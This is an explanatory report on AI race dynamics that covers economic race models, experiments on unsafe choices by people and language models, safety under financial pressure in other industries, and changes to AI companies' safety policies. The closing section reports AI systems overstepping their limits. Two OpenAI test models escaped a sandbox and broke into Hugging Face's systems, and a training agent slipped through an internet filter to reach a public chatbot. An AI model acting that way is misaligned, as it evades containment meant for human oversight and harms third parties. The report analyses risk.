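V is how much the danger falls if everyone delays by a month, N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. For three companies, this gives 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%. A common rule that set the same research share for every company to maximise their joint value would keep slowing them down until V fell to 0.25%.

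| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but a head start does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One company alone adopts the common-rule share | 0.06%; its rivals 35% | – | 57% |
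| Racing with 25% of computing power for safety | 75% | – | 53.6% |
| Common rule with 25% for safety | – | – | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, companies respond to more safety research by racing faster, which offsets some of its benefit. When each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, they put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this only because the model omits revenue during takeoff. Real companies need that revenue to pay their lenders.

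Gan took the 75%, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving it from the model. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to produce that split. The model therefore cannot show that AI companies race, only what would follow if they did.

Gan also repeated the calculations with a risk of 25% at full speed. A common rule lowers that risk to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the high-risk version. In the high-risk version, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap if the hazard externality remains, but only 39% if the externality has already been removed, for an average of 65%. In the low-risk version, the average is 44%, so the hazard externality explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

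Under some conditions the calibration fails, meaning that no value of κ makes racing companies choose a 50% research share:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The risk at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- The risk after a 12-month pause for safety research would still be above about 49%, compared with 40% in the main version.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable systems, not from the speed of progress. The main version assumes 50%.

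Racing can still be harmful when the model fails in this way. If takeoff at full speed lasts nine or twelve months and κ keeps its original value, companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research. If the risk is below 11.8%, impatience and the hazard externality push that share above 50% even without a prize. But the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5–10%, so this version of the model does not cover a forecaster who agrees with the typical researcher.

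The earlier example of racing with a fixed date assumed that a strong race adds 10 percentage points to the risk. Gan's gaps of 69 and 21 points are not better estimates of that increase, because they compare racing with a rule that almost stops capability research. A drop in investment would slow research much less.

### What an investment boom changes

A boom can increase the prize, bring in more competitors and make computing power cheaper. In the main version of Gan's model, the prize is worth three times what each company would be worth without it, and the risk is 75%. The risk falls to 49% if the prize is worth only as much as the company would be without it, and rises to 81% if the prize is worth nine times as much.

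Companies' choices depend only on the ratio of the prize to their other value, so a boom that doubled both would leave those choices unchanged. Higher valuations alone are therefore not evidence of more dangerous racing. It would be more worrying if investors came to believe that a single company would take most of the market.

In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each new company brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn instead split a fixed pool of resources among the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. They also find that adding firms increases both speed and the chance of catastrophe when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives.

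In the paper's model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as their number stays below a critical level. With more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago Harris (2026), an article about the paper, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, more money per firm always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer on arrival because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A boom that mostly funds a few existing developers could therefore shorten timelines while lowering the risk at any given date. If it also attracted enough new developers, it could shorten timelines and raise that risk.

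Cheaper computing power can also cut either way. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers divide computing power between performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power a developer uses for performance and safety, respectively, p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance, respectively. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make an AI safe as its performance improves.

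If cheap chips let a developer double both amounts, the odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. For identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Nobody knows the value of θ for AI that surpasses human experts.

If only one developer gets cheap computing power, the effect on risk depends on the size of the discount. If the discount is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, and the developer can make its AI almost perfectly safe. A smaller discount can increase the risk. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a narrow lead can be especially dangerous because the developers behind may cut safety to catch up. Funding a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often increases risk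 for a similar reason.

### What a bust changes

A bust could reverse these effects. In Gan's three-company model, the risk would fall from 75% to 53% if one company went bankrupt. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, smaller budgets delay AGI, and they make it safer if there are many firms but more dangerous if there are few.

However, a bust may leave companies with less to lose. Suppose it halves what each of Gan's three companies would be worth without the prize, but investors still expect winning to be worth just as much. The prize's share of the total rises from one half to two thirds. Racing companies would then accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by about 10.8%, up from 8.3%. This is above the level at which Gan's companies put everything except the 5% for safety into capability research and the risk is 81%. A heavily indebted developer with disappointing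 revenue might be in a similar position.

Higher discount rates also make racing more attractive. Raising the annual rate in Gan's formula from 3% to 9% increases the required reduction in danger from 8.3% to about 9.8%. A crash caused by rising interest rates could therefore make the surviving companies less willing to wait.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months regardless of the companies' finances, which leaves out what may be the most important effect of a bust. If a bust slowed that growth, it could lengthen the takeoff period even if the companies were just as eager to win.

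### When shared danger slows the race

If a catastrophe would destroy every company, self-interest might also restrain them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. They can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

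For example, suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety can keep up with development at half speed, and going faster brings a constant risk of disaster. Profits grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace themselves.

| Annual disaster risk when racing | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | The firms race |
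| 5–10% | Both race, or both pace themselves |
| Above 10% | The firms can pace themselves; racing at all times is no longer in their interest |

The lower limit is the growth that both firms give up by slowing down together. The upper limit is what a firm loses by slowing down alone, which is 10%, half of its own 20%. Above that, a firm that is slightly ahead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

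High risk doesn't lead to restraint if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because the leader would have to wait too long for safety to catch up. Restraint is also harder if firms can hide their best models. With a discount rate of 15% and a disaster risk of 5.5% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms will pace themselves only if each model becomes visible within about a year, because otherwise a firm could secretly build too large a lead.

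Countries might restrain themselves for similar reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

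The decision depends on C, the cost of losing control compared with the value of winning safely. If the states are equally capable, each pauses when it expects the other to pause, provided that

C ≥ W/(2(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The safety level when racing, s, is 0.85, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, this threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula gives about 8.9 for the level at which each state pauses even if its rival races. With W = 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

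Most people would probably consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning the race is good. By that standard, states that accepted the 15% figure should already be pausing. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little prospect of a moratorium, but argue that governments and the public are taking the danger more seriously. They also make pausing look attractive by assuming that a state that pauses can still win, and will then always keep control of its AI. The case for pausing would be weaker if some dangers remained after a long pause, or if a state could not check whether its rival had stopped.

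The opposite conclusion comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and each compares the payoff from going first with the payoff from following:

First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, S is the share that goes to the follower, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. Both payoffs include (1 − π)D, so that term doesn't affect which is larger.

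Suppose AGI is worth $5 trillion, deployment costs $1 trillion, the follower gets nothing, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player $20 trillion. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −$1 trillion for going first and −0.2 × 20 = −$4 trillion for following. Both players therefore rush to deploy, even though they expect to lose money. Tan calls the range of AGI values for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from $1.25 trillion to $6.25 trillion. If a catastrophe cost each player $100 trillion, the upper end would rise to $26.25 trillion.

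Concern about safety can make this worse. If each player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first appears to prevent $2 trillion of expected damage, and a player that fears catastrophe more has a stronger incentive to win.

### Why the models disagree

The main disagreement is about what a developer can prevent by holding back.

| Model | Danger that one developer can remove | Can rivals respond? | Effect of a greater shared danger |
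|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | None | No | No effect on who deploys or when |
| Gan | Its own third, with three companies | No, each chooses a constant research share | Some slowing |
| Roussel and colleagues | The part that depends on it winning | No, each decides once | A pause becomes possible, then certain |
| Fudenberg and Koh | All of it, while it is ahead | Yes | Restraint becomes possible, then racing at all times stops being worthwhile |

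In Tan's model, if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous AGI. If both could wait, each would get zero in the example instead of losing $1 trillion or $4 trillion. Tan leaves this option out because the model begins when the race is already under way. Tan contrasts this with a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still decide whether to race and may cooperate if the danger is great enough.

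Fudenberg and Koh's model probably describes ordinary competition between AI companies better than Tan's does, because the companies release new models every few months and can react to each other. Tan's model better describes a last step that gives one developer a permanent advantage, after which its rivals could no longer respond. A company might behave for years as Fudenberg and Koh predict and still rush the last step.

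The effect of information also depends on whether rivals can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival for speeding up by racing too, but only if they notice. Gan assumes that every company publishes its research immediately, so no company can get ahead and they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual open-source releases come later and leave out much of the research, so they would have a weaker effect.

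The models' results are more consistent on the prize. Racing becomes less dangerous with lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller prize share in Gan's, and a smaller winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues'. In the first example from Tan's model, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the value would be enough to stop anyone from deploying too early.

How much shared danger restrains developers also depends on how large they believe the danger is. Suppose the true risk of racing in the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model is 12% a year, but both firms think it is 3%. They will race, although firms that knew the true risk could have paced themselves. Developers who underestimate the danger may also find it easier to raise money during a boom, since investors have little reason to prefer a company that expects to slow down.

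## Experiments on racing and safety records in other industries

In most race models, a developer's choice between speed and safety depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers can observe such choices directly by paying people to play a simple version of the race. They can also study industries with long accident records, where commercial pressure and safety can both be measured.

### People in a simulated AI race

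In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns more points in that round. Two safe players earn 1 point each and two unsafe players earn 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earns 2.4 and leaves the rival 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2.

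The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk times the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser never faces this risk. Different versions of the experiment set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% and 90%.

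The table shows the average points per player for fixed strategies, calculated with the paper's formulas, and how often people actually chose unsafe development after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

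At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players who always chose safe development would earn far more than two who never did. But a player who always chose it against a rival who never did would earn only 5.4 points, so choosing safe development requires trusting the other player. People chose unsafe development more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players were less careful at 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation. That difference may have another cause, because the researchers added the 10% version months later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Players' risk-taking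 in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns that they had not predicted. The next table applies their estimates to a player who has a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development when the race is level and both players have just played safe.

| Previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
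| Only the rival unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Only the player unsafe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

The paper's title overstates the result. Falling behind made unsafe choices more likely for players whose own last move was safe, but less likely for the others. Even the clearest case, after two safe moves, is borderline (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113).

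The evidence that players copy their rivals is better. When a rival makes an unsafe move, a player's chance of making one rises from 50% to 65%. In the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, the chance rises only to 57%, and the result just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Every player had one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without competition. It does suggest that one company's risky conduct can spread to another, as in the models where firms race because they expect others to.

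### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
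| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but people varied much more. A computer sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two. Opus 5 nearly always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

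Instructions also had a large effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The rates of unsafe choices are therefore weak evidence of how careful a model is in general.

Models may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

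The version with more players used only the two small OpenAI models.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unlike in Gan's model, more competitors did not consistently lead to more unsafe choices. But the test is weak because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With a risk-loving personality, it did so 63% of the time when leading or tied and 50% when last. Unsafe choices also move a player forward, so the leaders are partly the players who were already taking more risks.

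### What the games leave out

The human players were members of the public playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes. AI executives know far more about their technology, and they have careers and companies to lose. They also deal with regulators and customers who remember past failures. These differences could make them more careful than the players.

The game's most important omission is the harm that risk-taking does to others. A setback in the game hurts only the winner who took the risk, and the loser keeps all the points earned so far. At a maximum risk of 90%, losing narrowly can even be a good strategy. In an AI catastrophe, the developers who lost the race would suffer too, along with everyone who never took part. In most of the race models, this hazard externality is one of the main reasons developers take too much risk.

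### Profits and airline accidents

Aviation has real experts and regulators, and victims outside the company. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She estimated how each airline's accident rate depended on its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking an accident's effect on profit for its cause. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected all airlines.

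A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, such as 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is only marginally significant, but the association was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That makes it less likely that good management explains both the high profits and the low accident rates.

The effect was strongest for small airlines, where the same increase in margin was associated with roughly 15–20% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily, or that government inspectors may watch them more closely. She could not tell whether financially weak airlines lacked the money for safety or had less to lose from an accident because they were already close to bankruptcy.

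Rose's estimates imply that an airline with collapsing profits becomes more dangerous, but later research implies the opposite. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, and BYU reports that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Airlines were therefore most dangerous when they were close to the goal, where a small saving could decide whether they reached it.

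A bust would affect many companies at once, so studies of whole industries are also relevant. In *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, Stamolampros found strong associations between US airline safety and general economic conditions, including fuel prices and stock-market volatility. He thinks managers' decisions are the most likely explanation. In older data, from 1955 to 1986, industry-wide profits had no detectable effect on accidents.

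The US government let airlines compete on price in 1978, which tested whether competition itself makes flying less safe. Rose's accident data to 1986 show no increase in risk after deregulation, although she describes the fear that the airlines' good safety record had depended on the old economic rules. Competition can evidently grow without more accidents, at least where safety inspections continue.

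### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw examined injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time and controlled for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the next year were 5.6% higher, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Future debt did not predict present injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

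Debt and injuries could still have a common cause, such as a change of management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared workplaces at affected companies with similar workplaces at unaffected ones.

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on foreign profits brought home, 2004 | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer |
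| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those with a lot of debt coming due | 11.9% more |
| Oil-price changes, 2002–2009 | Oil producers, at their workplaces outside oil extraction | 8.4% fewer when prices rose |

The estimates are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets. Each comparison has weaknesses. Injury trends at the two groups of workplaces already differed before the credit crisis, and the oil comparison includes only 19 affected companies. But all three results are in the same direction, which unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce.

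Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan contracts often contain covenants, conditions such as a limit on debt relative to profit, and lenders gain influence over a company that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after such a breach, as lenders push companies to cut costs.

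### Just meeting the forecast

Companies can face financial pressure even when they have enough cash. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at US companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with those at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The data cover 868 companies from 2002 to 2011.

About one worker in 24 was injured in a year at companies that barely met financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. Magelssen (2017), in a university report on the study, puts the difference at roughly 12%, or 5–15% after controlling for other factors. Workers at the companies that barely met forecasts had heavier workloads, and managers there had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending.

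This fits Madsen's finding that airlines were least safe near their profit goals. In both cases, safety suffered most when giving up a little of it could still change the outcome. An AI developer that needs one more successful launch to close a funding round might therefore be more tempted to shorten its tests than a developer with no hope of raising the money.

Attention from financial markets can also improve safety, but only if analysts can find out about injuries. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where unions and internal controls are weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results.

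### Why a bust may not make developers more careful

A boom may not make companies safer, even though it gives them more money. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied US metal mines using changes in world metal prices that no single mine could have caused. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. But changes that gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable reduced injuries.

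High prices make every hour of lost production more expensive, and a boom does the same to time spent testing AI. If a new model will bring in $100 million a week, four more weeks of tests cost $400 million in lost revenue. If a boom doubles demand, the same tests cost $800 million. The developer can more easily afford them but has a stronger reason to skip them. In the mines, the higher cost of lost production outweighed the benefit of the additional cash.

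The effect of a bust on safety should therefore depend on its cause:

| Change | Cost of delaying a release | Money for safety | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers want more AI | Higher | More | Worse, if AI developers behave like the mines |
| Investors provide more money, demand unchanged | Unchanged | More | Better |
| Customers want less AI | Lower | Less | Better, if AI developers behave like the mines |
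| Investors withdraw, demand unchanged | Unchanged | Less | Worse |

A collapse in demand could make developers more careful on balance, because they would lose less by waiting. The last case is more worrying, because developers would still be rewarded for releasing quickly but would run out of money for safety. The rout of autumn 2026 looked more like this case, since lenders were nervous while AI chips sold well. New investment can also do harm if it brings more competitors into the race, an effect the table leaves out.

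Financial pressure would affect some developers more than others. Google can pay for safety work from its advertising profits, much as the large airlines in Rose's study seem to have protected their safety spending. Developers that depend on their next funding round are more like the small airlines.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The effects in these studies are mostly between 5% and 15%. If financial pressure raised the risk of AI catastrophe by 12%, a forecaster's estimate of 20% would become 22.4%. This change is modest, but there is little reason to expect the same percentage for AI, because the other industries have protections that would work less well against an AI catastrophe.

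Workplace injuries give companies frequent feedback on safety. American workers suffer more than 3.5 million injuries and illnesses a year, so a company that neglects safety can soon see the results. Liability also gives companies a reason to care. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, using many assumptions, that each injury costs the employer about $99,000 through higher wages, lost production and other expenses. If an AI catastrophe killed most people, there might be nobody left to claim compensation, and no developer could pay it.

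Outsiders also help keep these industries safe. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit forecasts and injuries at companies with strong unions, government contracts, or insurance premiums that depended on their injury record. Airlines have government inspectors and insurers who can charge more for a poor record. Insurers could not set a premium for AI catastrophe this way because they have no past losses to base it on. Financial pressure might therefore reduce safety more in AI than it did in these industries. But a catastrophe would also kill the executives who allowed it, which gives them a personal reason for caution that a factory manager lacks.

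Researchers will not be able to measure the effect of financial pressure on catastrophes the way they measured its effect on injuries. They need roughly 800 accidents in each group they compare to distinguish a 10% difference in accident rates from chance. Rose studied nearly 1,000 accidents in total but could not reliably determine whether the effect differed between small and large airlines.

Less serious failures of AI systems are more common than catastrophes, so researchers could count those instead. Rose did something similar with airline incidents, which are hazardous events that end without serious injury or damage. They were almost 30 times as frequent as accidents. Small and medium-sized airlines had fewer incidents when their profits were higher, and the same was true of accidents. But large airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher, and Rose warned that careful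 airlines may report more of them. A count of AI incidents would have the same problem, because a developer under financial pressure could look less for failures and therefore report fewer.

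## How AI companies have acted under commercial pressure

Researchers can study what AI companies do when safety requires time or money, though they cannot yet count AI failures the way Rose counted airline incidents. The companies publish safety policies and often explain why they change them.

### What a case has to show

A company may drop a safety measure for reasons unrelated to its rivals, for instance because a test never finds anything. Evidence that racing pressure raised the risk must therefore show that the company weakened a safety measure, that competition was one of its reasons, and that it would probably have acted differently without competition.

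The last point is usually the hardest to establish. Suppose a developer cuts testing from four weeks to two, and an executive attributes the cut to a rival's upcoming launch. If engineers had already replaced half the tests with faster automated ones, the developer might have made the same cut without a rival.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. If a company delays a model for safety reasons, that does not show that competition is harmless, because the company might have waited longer without rivals.

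### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered both development and release.

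Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that the system has no dangerous goals, and that even a powerful state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and published reports on the risks, but it does not promise to stop if it cannot make that argument.

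Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

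Anthropic mentioned competition more directly elsewhere. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

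Anthropic weakened a commitment and gave competition as a reason. An appendix to the policy is unusually good evidence that the company would have acted differently without rivals. It keeps the old promise if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic would then delay development and release until it could make a strong argument for safety, or until it lost its lead.

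It is less clear that the change has increased the risk so far. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while reckless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had also introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at reasonable cost. The old promise would have mattered only if a later model had needed safeguards that Anthropic could not provide. By September, Anthropic's chief executive was writing that AI had started to help build its successors, the kind of ability the old policy was meant to catch. But Anthropic had left most of the safeguards above ASL-3 undefined, so nobody can say whether it would have had to pause.

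The new version also adds some protections. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must let outside experts with no financial interest in the company review the reports on highly capable models. These measures make it easier to see how dangerous a model is, but they don't require Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic had loosened its policy before without mentioning competitors, as its own list of changes shows.

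| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, before it needs full new tests | Frequent tests left teams too little time for thorough ones |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers did not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Competition, unclear tests and weak regulation |

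The May 2025 change looks suspicious because Anthropic started applying the ASL-3 standard to its models that month, and it may have lowered the standard to meet it. But without evidence that competition played a part, this does not count as a case of racing pressure.

### Clauses about what rivals do

OpenAI has a similar policy. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before releasing it. Models with "Critical" capability also need safeguards during development. A staff group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

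The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The reasoning behind such a clause is sound for some kinds of misuse. Suppose 1,000 criminals want help with a cyberattack, and one developer's safeguards stop all but 50 of them. If a rival then offers an equally capable model without safeguards, all 1,000 can get help from it, and the first developer's safeguards no longer prevent much harm.

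A rival's carelessness does not excuse a developer from guarding against loss of control, because each uncontrolled system adds its own danger. If every developer without proper safeguards has an independent 2% chance of losing control of its AI, one such developer creates a 2% risk and two create a risk of almost 4%. A careless rival may still put a careful developer under commercial pressure.

Some clauses in Anthropic's appendix call for stronger precautions when competitors have better ones. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that those models are safe, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it does. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay its models.

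These promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing, which Anthropic admits it often won't. A developer could trigger the clause by exaggerating its precautions, but would not trigger it if it kept good precautions secret.

### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to test new models, down from several months in the past. People who knew about the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

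If the report is right, OpenAI cut testing time, and competition was at least one reason. But automation could explain part of the cut, and the number of days is weak evidence of how many dangers the testers missed. To measure the effect on risk, researchers would need to repeat the tests with more time and see what else they found.

### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI has also slowed development for safety reasons. In July 2026, two models it was testing escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical"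 level for hacking.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), tighter security caused "significant costs and delays". Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's decision with Meta's rush to expand.

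A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI would restart only after engineers had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again to look for others. OpenAI gave up training the model involved and resumed the other work on 1 October, without live internet access.

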